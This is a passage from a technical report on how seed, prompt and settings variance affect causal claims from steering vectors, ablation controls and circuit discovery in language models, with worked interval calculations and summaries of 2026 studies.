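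The two models again differed in the human ratings. Steering made DeepSeek state the correct fact to mistaken users 17 percentage points more often, without an unacceptable loss when users were right. Qwen's rate rose by less than 2 points, which was not distinguishable from zero.

### Controls have seeds too

The seed that draws a control can matter as much as any seed in the intervention. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, looks for attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, so that after "A B … A" the model predicts B. The test is to set those heads' outputs to zero and compare the result with zeroing equally many other heads in the same layers. Xu originally drew one random set of heads per model, then repeated one version of the control with eight more seeds. The table shows how often the model predicted B:

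| Model | Unedited | Original random set | Mean of eight more sets | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |

On Pythia 1B, removing the original random set of heads made the model almost nine times as accurate. Xu tried removing the heads most suspected of causing this separately, and also removing the set without them, but found no consistent explanation. On OLMo 1B, the nine random draws gave similar results, so one would have been enough.

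The variation also weakens the comparison with the selected heads. Zeroing the 11 selected heads in Pythia 1B reduced accuracy to 0%, but zeroing one of the random sets reduced it to 0.65%. None of the nine random sets matched the selected heads, but with only nine sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/10.

Xu recommends at least five seeds when a control has a large or unexpected effect, and considers one enough when the effect is small. The flaw in this rule is that researchers can tell one seed is enough only after trying several. On Pythia 1B, a single draw could easily have given a result near the unedited model's 4%, and nobody would have had a reason to draw another.

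Jung and colleagues tested how steering changes the events in stories written by OLMo-3.1-32B. They trained a probe to predict whether the next event would change a relationship between characters, then added or subtracted the probe's direction throughout the story. Their control was one random vector, perpendicular to the probe's direction, which they kept for all strengths. These are the changes in the share of social events, in percentage points, at the two highest strengths:

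| Strength | Direction added | Direction subtracted | Random vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | −6.6 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | −7.8 |

The 95% intervals for the random vector's effect exclude zero at both strengths. Relative to the random vector, adding the direction at strength 16 has an effect of +23.7 points and subtracting it has an effect of −17.8 points. Both effects remain large, but adding now looks stronger than subtracting, the reverse of the comparison with the unsteered model.

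The 100 stories per condition measure the effect of this random vector fairly precisely, but not how much the effect would vary across other random vectors, a limit Jung and colleagues acknowledge. Subtracting the same vector would also have helped, because if adding and subtracting it both reduced social events, the likely cause would be general disturbance. If they had opposite effects, the vector probably happened to include something relevant to social events.

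The control in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* comes from a single generation run, unlike the main experiments. It showed no clear trend as the strength increased, and the paper concludes that the effect depends on the specific orientation of its vector. That conclusion is reasonable if other draws of the control behave the same way, but the results on Pythia 1B show that this is not guaranteed.

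### Specific but not unique

Passing a control supports the claim that a direction's effect is specific, meaning that at the layer and strength tested, it changes the measured behaviour more than nearly all directions from the control family do. How much this establishes depends on the family. Outperforming random vectors rules out a general effect of the push's size, and outperforming sign-randomised vectors also shows that the labels matter.

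Neither result shows that the direction is unique. In Qwen3-14B, a cosine of 0.3 with the real vector is about 21 standard deviations from the mean for random vectors, so random sampling would practically never produce one. Yet controls with that cosine had 73% of the real vector's effect. Random controls therefore don't test the directions most likely to work as well as v.

Gao and colleagues constructed a rival to their steering vector by averaging the gradients of the answer labels' logits and rescaling the result to the steering vector's length. The gradient vector moved the model towards the original label by 0.417, compared with 0.215 for the steering vector, even though the cosine between the two averaged only 0.33.

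Controls also can't show what a direction represents. In the prompts that Luo and colleagues used to build their anti-sycophancy vector, every positive answer began with "No" and every negative one with "Yes". A vector that only made "No" more likely could pass all three types of control, because random vectors don't have that effect and randomising the signs removes it on average.

The relabelling experiment by Gao and colleagues shows that this can happen in practice. With the original labels, their vector shifted the score towards the target answer by 4.63 more than the average of five random vectors of the same length. When they assigned the labels to different answers, the same vector's advantage over random vectors ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. The original comparison with random vectors was correct, but the vector was largely specific to the label.

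## What the variance means for causal claims

By relabelling the answers, Gao and colleagues found that a vector with a large, repeatable effect was mostly acting on the label. Whether a second laboratory has reproduced a result therefore depends on which claim the first one made. Suppose a laboratory adds a vector to a model and refusals rise by 12 percentage points. It could make any of these claims:

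| Claim | Variation that threatens it | Repetition that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Local effect: this vector raises refusals on prompts like these, at this layer and strength | choice of test prompts, decoding, grading | same vector, new prompts from the same source |
| Generalisation: it also does so on other prompts | wording, format, answer labels, topic | same vector, prompts that somebody else wrote |
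| Specificity: other directions would not do the same | draw of the control directions | many draws from several control families |
| Necessity: the model needs this direction to refuse | method of removal, other routes to refusal | another removal method, then a new search in the edited model |
| Representation: this direction is how the model represents refusal | all of the above, and the seed, data and formula behind the vector | new vectors from new data and other methods |

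Luo and colleagues tested several such claims separately, and their anti-sycophancy vector passed some tests and failed others. Most papers are less explicit. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them, and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence. The researchers call these gaps "potential" because the figure depends on how much a reader takes verbs such as "encodes" to imply.

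An edit that has one effect on some inputs can have the opposite effect on others, so a local effect may not generalise. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) added a fixed vector, built to favour correct answers, to Gemma-3-4B on two multiple-choice datasets. The vector raised the correct answer more than the incorrect one when the unsteered model already gave the correct answer more probability, and did the reverse when the model preferred the incorrect one. If the effect were +5 on the first kind of question and −5 on the second, a test set with 80% of the first kind would give an average of +3, and one with equal shares would give zero. Adding questions from the same source would make each average more precise but would not reduce the difference between them.

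Necessity is harder to test than the other effects. Joshi and colleagues point out that patching a component can change behaviour even if the model has other routes to the same behaviour. They argue that necessity is a counterfactual claim about a particular input, which requires a model of what stays fixed when the component is removed. That requirement seems too strict for edits to activations. With greedy decoding and a fixed numerical environment, a researcher can rerun the same prompt without the direction and see what the model would have done. The harder problem is deciding what counts as removing the direction. LEACE and SAL, for instance, gave very different estimates of how much models depend on part of speech. And if refusals survive an ablation, a new search in the ablated model may find the direction that replaced the first.

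### An average over prompts, seeds and settings

To say exactly what an experiment estimates, let y(x, s, λ) be the change in behaviour on prompt x when the vector comes from a run with seed s and the researcher applies it with settings λ. The estimand is

θ = E[y(x, s, λ)],

where the average runs over stated populations of prompts, seeds and settings. A laboratory that freezes one vector and one operating point estimates an average over prompts alone. A laboratory that claims "this method raises refusals by 12 points" also has to average over seeds. If the method includes a search for the layer and strength, every seed needs its own search.

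Settings fit this scheme less well than prompts do, because researchers don't choose layers at random from a population. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats the temperature and the model as fixed and lets test items and prompt wordings vary. It also requires all wordings to measure the same thing, with the same task, answer format and scoring. By that rule, results for paraphrases of a question should be averaged together, but results for relabelled answers should arguably be reported separately. Averaging over relabellings could hide the pattern that Gao and colleagues found.

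With the settings fixed, a simple model of the result for seed s, prompt x and decoding repeat r is

y_sxr = θ + a_s + b_x + c_sx + e_sxr.

Here a_s is the effect of the seed, b_x is the effect of the prompt, c_sx allows some seeds to do better on some prompts, and e_sxr is decoding noise. If the terms are independent, the variance of the average over n_s seeds, n_x prompts and n_r repeats is

σ_a²/n_s + σ_b²/n_x + σ_c²/(n_s n_x) + σ_e²/(n_s n_x n_r).

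*Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of reinforcement-learning agents, uses this model with training seeds and maps in place of vector seeds and prompts. It also calculates how much of the spread between seeds is evaluation noise. Researchers can check for this noise in steering by evaluating the same vector twice. If the scores differ by several points, part of the apparent variance between seeds comes from decoding.

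### How wide should the interval be?

Suppose the measured effect is 12 points, the choice of test prompts contributes a standard error of 2, and results vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 6. For simplicity, this example omits the last two terms of the variance formula.

| What the researcher does | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One seed, ignoring seed variance | 2 | 12 ± 3.9 |
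| One seed, counting seed variance | √(2² + 6²) = 6.3 | 12 ± 12.4 |
| Five seeds on the same prompts | √(2² + 6²/5) = 3.3 | 12 ± 6.6 |
| Five seeds, each with its own prompts | √((2² + 6²)/5) = 2.8 | 12 ± 5.5 |

The first two rows use the same data, and both intervals can be correct because they estimate different effects. The interval of ±3.9 is for the effect of the laboratory's existing vector, which will not change, so it is the one a company needs if it plans to deploy that vector. The interval of ±12.4 is for the average effect of the method, and it includes zero. It is the relevant interval for a second laboratory that plans to run the method from scratch.

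A researcher cannot estimate the seed standard deviation from a single run, so the second row uses the value of 6 from earlier work. The last two rows also treat the standard deviation as known. If the researcher instead estimates it from the five seeds, the interval in the third row widens from ±6.6 to about ±7.5. A sample standard deviation of 6 from five runs is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 3.6 to 17.

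*Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) suggests a way to cover both sources without a formula. The researcher bootstraps the test data separately for each seed, pools the scores and takes an interval from the pool. In this example, the interval would be roughly ±11, much wider than ±6.6. Pooling does not average out the spread between seeds, so the interval mostly describes where a single run's result is likely to fall. That is useful for someone who will run the method once, but the interval is too wide for the method's average effect.

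### Why more seeds do not fix the prompts

If every seed uses the same test prompts, the prompt error is the same in every run, so averaging over seeds doesn't reduce it. An unusually easy set of prompts raises all the results and their average. In the example, the interval narrows to ±4.7 with 20 seeds and would still be ±3.9 with infinitely many.

Using many seeds can make a result look more precise than it is. A researcher who runs 100 seeds on the same prompts might calculate the standard error from the spread between them, 6/√100 = 0.6, and report a 95% interval of ±1.2. The true standard error also includes the prompt error of 2, which makes it √(2² + 0.6²), or 2.1, so the interval would contain the true average only about 43% of the time. Running five seeds, each with its own prompt set, avoids the problem because the spread between runs then includes the prompt error.

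Psychologists face the same issue when many participants respond to the same words or pictures. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that if an analysis ignores the choice of stimuli, adding participants raises its false positive rate, which can approach 100%. Here, seeds correspond to participants and test prompts to stimuli.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the variance of a score into data variance, from the choice of questions, and prediction variance, from the model's varying answers. Repeated decoding reduces only prediction variance, which was typically the larger of the two in comparisons of two models on the same questions. Using the same questions cancels much of the variation in difficulty and leaves the noise in the answers, so this result need not conflict with the small effect of decoding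 seeds in the agent study described at the start of the report. Steered and unsteered outputs are usually paired in this way, so repeated sampling may reduce error more than one would expect from the raw scores, but it doesn't measure how results vary across new vectors.

### Circuit discovery as estimation

The clearest attempt to trace variance through an interpretability pipeline concerns circuits, not directions. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of inputs. Their circuits are sets of edges, the connections between a model's components. Finding one takes three steps:

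1. For an input x and a corrupted version x′, run the model on x but replace the signal along edge e with its value from x′. The edge's score is S = Y(x, M_e(x′)) − Y(x, M_e(x)), where M_e is the signal and Y is the output measure.
2. Average each edge's score over the dataset.
3. Apply a selection rule that keeps the most important edges.

They ran this on GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. The three tasks were naming the recipient in a sentence, choosing a singular or plural verb, and completing a span of years with a later year. They repeated the whole procedure on 100 bootstrap resamples of the data.

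The scores already varied widely across inputs in the first step. When the researchers calculated them exactly in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation was often about half the mean. With the faster gradient approximation that most circuit studies use, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Méloux and colleagues conclude that an edge's causal effect is not a fixed property. The effect does vary between inputs, but its average can still be stable. If the standard deviation across inputs is half the mean, the average over 100 inputs has a standard error of 5% of the mean. If the standard deviation equals the mean, the standard error is 10%. Errors of this size hardly matter for estimating the effect of one edge. They matter much more for selecting a few dozen edges from many thousands, because they can move edges with nearly equal scores across the cut-off.

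The final circuits did vary considerably:

| Change to the data | Mean Jaccard overlap | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets from the same source | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share about 72% of their edges.

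The rows are not fully comparable. Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the verb task, and circuits for that task had errors around 0.75, at least in the instruction-tuned Llama, so its omission may partly explain the low error in the last row. New datasets also changed the circuits less than bootstrap resamples did, which is odd because an ordinary average should vary about equally under both if the datasets are the same size. Either the new datasets were larger or the repeated inputs in a bootstrap sample disturb the selection rule. In both cases, 0.561 may be too pessimistic an estimate of what a second laboratory would find with its own data.

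Changing the settings had some of the largest effects. On the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama, one configuration produced a circuit with 28 edges and another produced one with 10. The circuits shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086, yet their errors were almost the same, at 0.19 and 0.20. This is good evidence that very different circuits can do equally well. A similar result on the recipient task is less informative. Two configurations produced circuits that shared a single edge, but both circuits gave different outputs from the full model on 69% of inputs, so neither had captured the behaviour.

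Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap resamples.

### What carries over to directions

The variation across inputs carries over directly, since a vector with a positive average effect can still move many samples the wrong way.

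Only some of these methods include a selection step. A difference in means changes smoothly with the data, and no edge or feature drops out when a score falls just below a threshold. That helps explain why resampled steering vectors agreed so closely. But a pipeline that then chooses a layer, an SAE feature or a set of attention heads is again sensitive to small changes in scores. Suppose the true scores of two layers are 0.51 and 0.50, and each measured score has an independent standard error of 0.02. A laboratory will pick the worse layer 36% of the time, and two laboratories will disagree 46% of the time. Picking the worse layer lowers the true score by only 0.01, so laboratories can reproduce the effect even when they disagree about the layer.

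The 0.8 threshold does not transfer to vectors, since it applies to overlaps between sets.

### Certifying an effect while watching the results

Researchers often check results as they arrive and stop collecting data when the evidence seems strong enough. An ordinary 95% interval is valid only at a sample size chosen in advance. If there is no effect and a researcher checks the interval at five equally spaced points, the chance that it excludes zero at least once is about 14%.

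Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, addresses this with confidence sequences. These are intervals C₁, C₂, … for which

P(θ is in C_n for every n) ≥ 95%,

so a researcher may check after every test and stop at any time. The estimand is

θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π,

where Y is a score between 0 and 1, D is a stated distribution of inputs and Π is a stated distribution of interventions.

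One way to build the sequence is to use only the sample size and the range of the score. For 95% confidence, its half-width after n tests is √(log(2/δ_n)/(2n)), where δ_n = 0.3/(π²n²). The allowed errors δ_n add up to 5% over all n. This method is simple but gives wide intervals.

The other way is to imagine, for each candidate value m, a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. If m is the true average, the game is fair, and the gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%. The interval therefore excludes every m for which the gambler has reached 20 dollars. When the scores vary little, the gambler reaches 20 dollars quickly if m is wrong, so the interval shrinks fast.

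Asiaee tested circuits of 3 to 13 attention heads for the recipient task in GPT-2 Small. The test copies the heads' activations from a clean prompt into a run on a corrupted prompt. The score is the share of the lost behaviour that returns, cut off at 0 and 1:

(patched − corrupted)/(clean − corrupted).

These are the numbers of tests needed to certify an average recovery of at least 0.90 or 0.95 with the betting method:

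| Circuit | Estimated recovery | Tests for 0.90 | Tests for 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 heads | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 heads | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

The simpler method needed 1,875 tests to certify the 13-head circuit at 0.90 and could not certify it at 0.95 within 2,000. After 2,000 tests, the half-widths were about 0.070 for the simpler method and 0.005 for the betting method.

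Certification applies only to the stated interventions. In another experiment, Asiaee removed half of a layer's 512 units from a small image classifier, keeping those whose activations varied most, and then swapped activations between images in both the original and the reduced network. When each remaining unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the two networks agreed on 99% of tests, and 64 tests were enough to certify agreement of at least 90%. With a 50% chance, they agreed on only 69%. Certification for steering would likewise depend on the distribution of steering strengths.

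The circuits in these tests were already fixed, so the intervals leave out the search variation that Méloux and colleagues measured. To certify a method that produces vectors, the distribution Π would have to include the seed. If a lab trains five vectors and tests each on 400 prompts, treating the 2,000 scores as independent tests would again ignore seed variance, because there are only five independent vectors. Drawing a new seed for every test would be valid, but it would take far more compute for a retrained SAE than for a difference in means on resampled prompts.

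Scanning many candidates also weakens the guarantee. With a Bonferroni correction, each of 100 candidate vectors would need a 99.95% interval. Asiaee states that neither the guarantee nor the correction establishes whether the score captures the mechanism of interest. The 3-head and 13-head circuits both passed at 0.95, and the certificates are no basis for calling either one *the* circuit.

### The case for judging vectors by what they do

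On the practical reading, an intervention is a tool judged by its measured effect. If adding a particular vector raises refusals by 12 points on a large random sample of prompts, that is a fact about the model, however the vector was found. Other seeds may give worse or very different vectors, but nobody has to use them. A method may suit control well even if its vectors vary, as long as their effects stay the same.

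The same holds for vectors that steer against the concept they detect. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) computed difference-in-means vectors at individual attention heads. Some vectors separated texts with and without a concept very well, but adding them consistently made the model express the concept less. The researchers found such vectors in three models and across five concepts, and developed a way to identify them without generating text, by checking how steering one head changes the activations of later heads. Flipping the sign of the identified vectors improved an established steering method in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%.

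Joshi and colleagues make the best case against stopping there, in response to Nanda and colleagues' proposal to judge interpretability by success on well-chosen practical tasks. Such success matters only if it carries over to the real goal, and Joshi and colleagues argue that this requires ruling out internal explanations that would allow success on the task but lead to failure later. Their example is a set of SAE-based classifiers that failed when the data changed.

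This objection is strong where nobody can sample the future prompts, as with new kinds of jailbreak, but much weaker where sampling is possible. A company that can test a vector on a random sample of its users' prompts can estimate how well it works on those prompts without knowing why it works. An explanation of the mechanism based on the same test prompts may also fail on new ones, but researchers can use it to predict where failure is likely and choose which prompts to try. For example, a researcher who suspects that one of Gao and colleagues' vectors acts on the label "C" has a reason to swap the labels.

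### What a claim about representation needs

On the representational reading, an intervention is meant to show how the model itself handles a concept. Joshi and colleagues distinguish explanations that serve a purpose from explanations that describe what is really there. One working vector supports only the first kind, and measuring its effect more precisely doesn't change that. Under one relabelling, the vector of Gao and colleagues moved the model towards the original label by 3.00 (95% interval 2.98 to 3.03), with the same sign in 94% of pairs, but its effect on the intended meaning was −0.33. On a dataset of everyday moral judgements, however, the vectors followed the meaning more than the label, so a researcher cannot assume either outcome without testing.

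Repeated searches can also agree on a mechanism that the model does not normally use. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such mechanisms in four language models. They added units that respond only when an activation exceeds its highest value on the benchmark prompts. The units are therefore inactive on those prompts and do not change the model's answers, but an intervention can push the activations high enough to switch them on.

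Liu and Chen then trained distributed alignment search on the edited models. In a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", the planted units supplied more than half of the decision in 81% to 100% of the successful swaps, as long as they worked by driving individual neurons outside their normal range. For singular and plural verbs, the share ranged from under 1% in some GPT-2 tests to 76% in one set of tests on Qwen2.5-7B. On the three larger models, the researchers used three seeds that changed the prompts, the planted directions and the start of the search, and their main conclusions stayed the same. So a search can find the wrong mechanism reproducibly. (One of their GPT-2 runs was less reproducible in another respect. With the same seed on a different graphics processor, some scores for detecting wrong mechanisms changed by up to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.)

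Planting a mechanism shows only that the problem is possible. Makelov and colleagues had earlier constructed a similar case, and Wu and colleagues disputed how often such cases occur in practice. In the unmodified models, Liu and Chen found that at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that was barred from using the most obvious directions, where 49 of 154 successes on the verb task relied on such neurons. But their test caught at most 2.6% of the planted mechanisms that kept every neuron within its normal range and made only the combination unusual. The low rate in unmodified models is therefore reassuring only about mechanisms that push individual neurons outside their normal range.

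Detecting a concept consistently across seeds also does not show that a direction controls behaviour. In *Topological Steering*, the gains that held across seeds were in how well a direction separates harmful from harmless activations, not in how much it changes refusals. Torop and colleagues' inverted vectors also separate activations well, but they push the behaviour the opposite way.

Better evidence comes from showing that different vectors act through the same parts of the model. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) reports that refusal vectors obtained in different ways rely on functionally similar circuits, which need only about 10% of the model's edges. If that is right, a claim about the shared pathway could hold even though a claim about any one vector would not. But the model might use this pathway only when steered, like the ones Liu and Chen planted. To test this, a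 researcher could disable the pathway and check whether the unsteered model stops refusing harmful requests.

Sceptics can reply that the representational claim is impossible to establish, because if many vectors have the same effect, as the earlier proofs suggest, no experiment on effects can single out the true one. This is a good argument against claims about a unique vector, but it does not rule out claims about what all the working vectors have in common. Joshi and colleagues similarly suggest that steering may only require identifying a subspace for the concept, whereas editing a particular fact may require identifying its individual components.

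Repeated runs can help to find that common part. Suppose that many seeds give unit vectors with equally strong effects but cosines of only 0.3 with each other. The simplest description is

v_i = √0.3 m + √0.7 r_i,

where m is a unit vector that all the runs share, and the r_i are unit vectors perpendicular to m and to each other. The average over five runs has a cosine of 0.83 with m, and the average over 20 runs has a cosine of 0.95. The researcher can then steer with the shared part √0.3 m and with the leftover part √0.7 r_i separately. If the shared part has the full effect and the leftovers have none, the runs disagreed only about components that don't matter for this behaviour. If the leftovers work on their own, there are several routes to the behaviour, and no single direction deserves the name of the concept.

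Even if the part shared across runs works, it could reflect the answer format or quirks of the dataset, because every run may have used the same ones. Tests with new seeds therefore also need new data and new formats. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also calls for testing an explanation against explicit alternatives, instead of only measuring how much it varies. The title refers to a study in which standard brain-scan analyses found apparent social emotions in a dead fish. For a refusal direction, the alternatives would include a direction for the word "No", a general disturbance of the model, and whatever the same procedure finds in a network with random weights.
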